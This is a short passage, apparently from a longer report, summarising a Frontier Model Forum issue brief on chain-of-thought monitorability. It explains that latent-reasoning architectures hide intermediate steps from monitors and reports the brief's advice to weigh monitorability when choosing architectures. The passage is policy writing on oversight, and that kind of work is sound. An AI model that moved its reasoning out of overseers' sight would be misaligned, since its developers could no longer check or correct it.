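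OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that takes a firmer position. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent-reasoning architectures, at least until researchers can learn as much from hidden states as from a written chain of thought. It advises developers to consider monitorability scores when they choose architectures, and perhaps to forgo a change that reduces monitorability if it would make a model only slightly more capable. The brief is advisory, and none of the three companies is known to have publicly promised to cap depth or avoid recurrence whose intermediate steps go unread.
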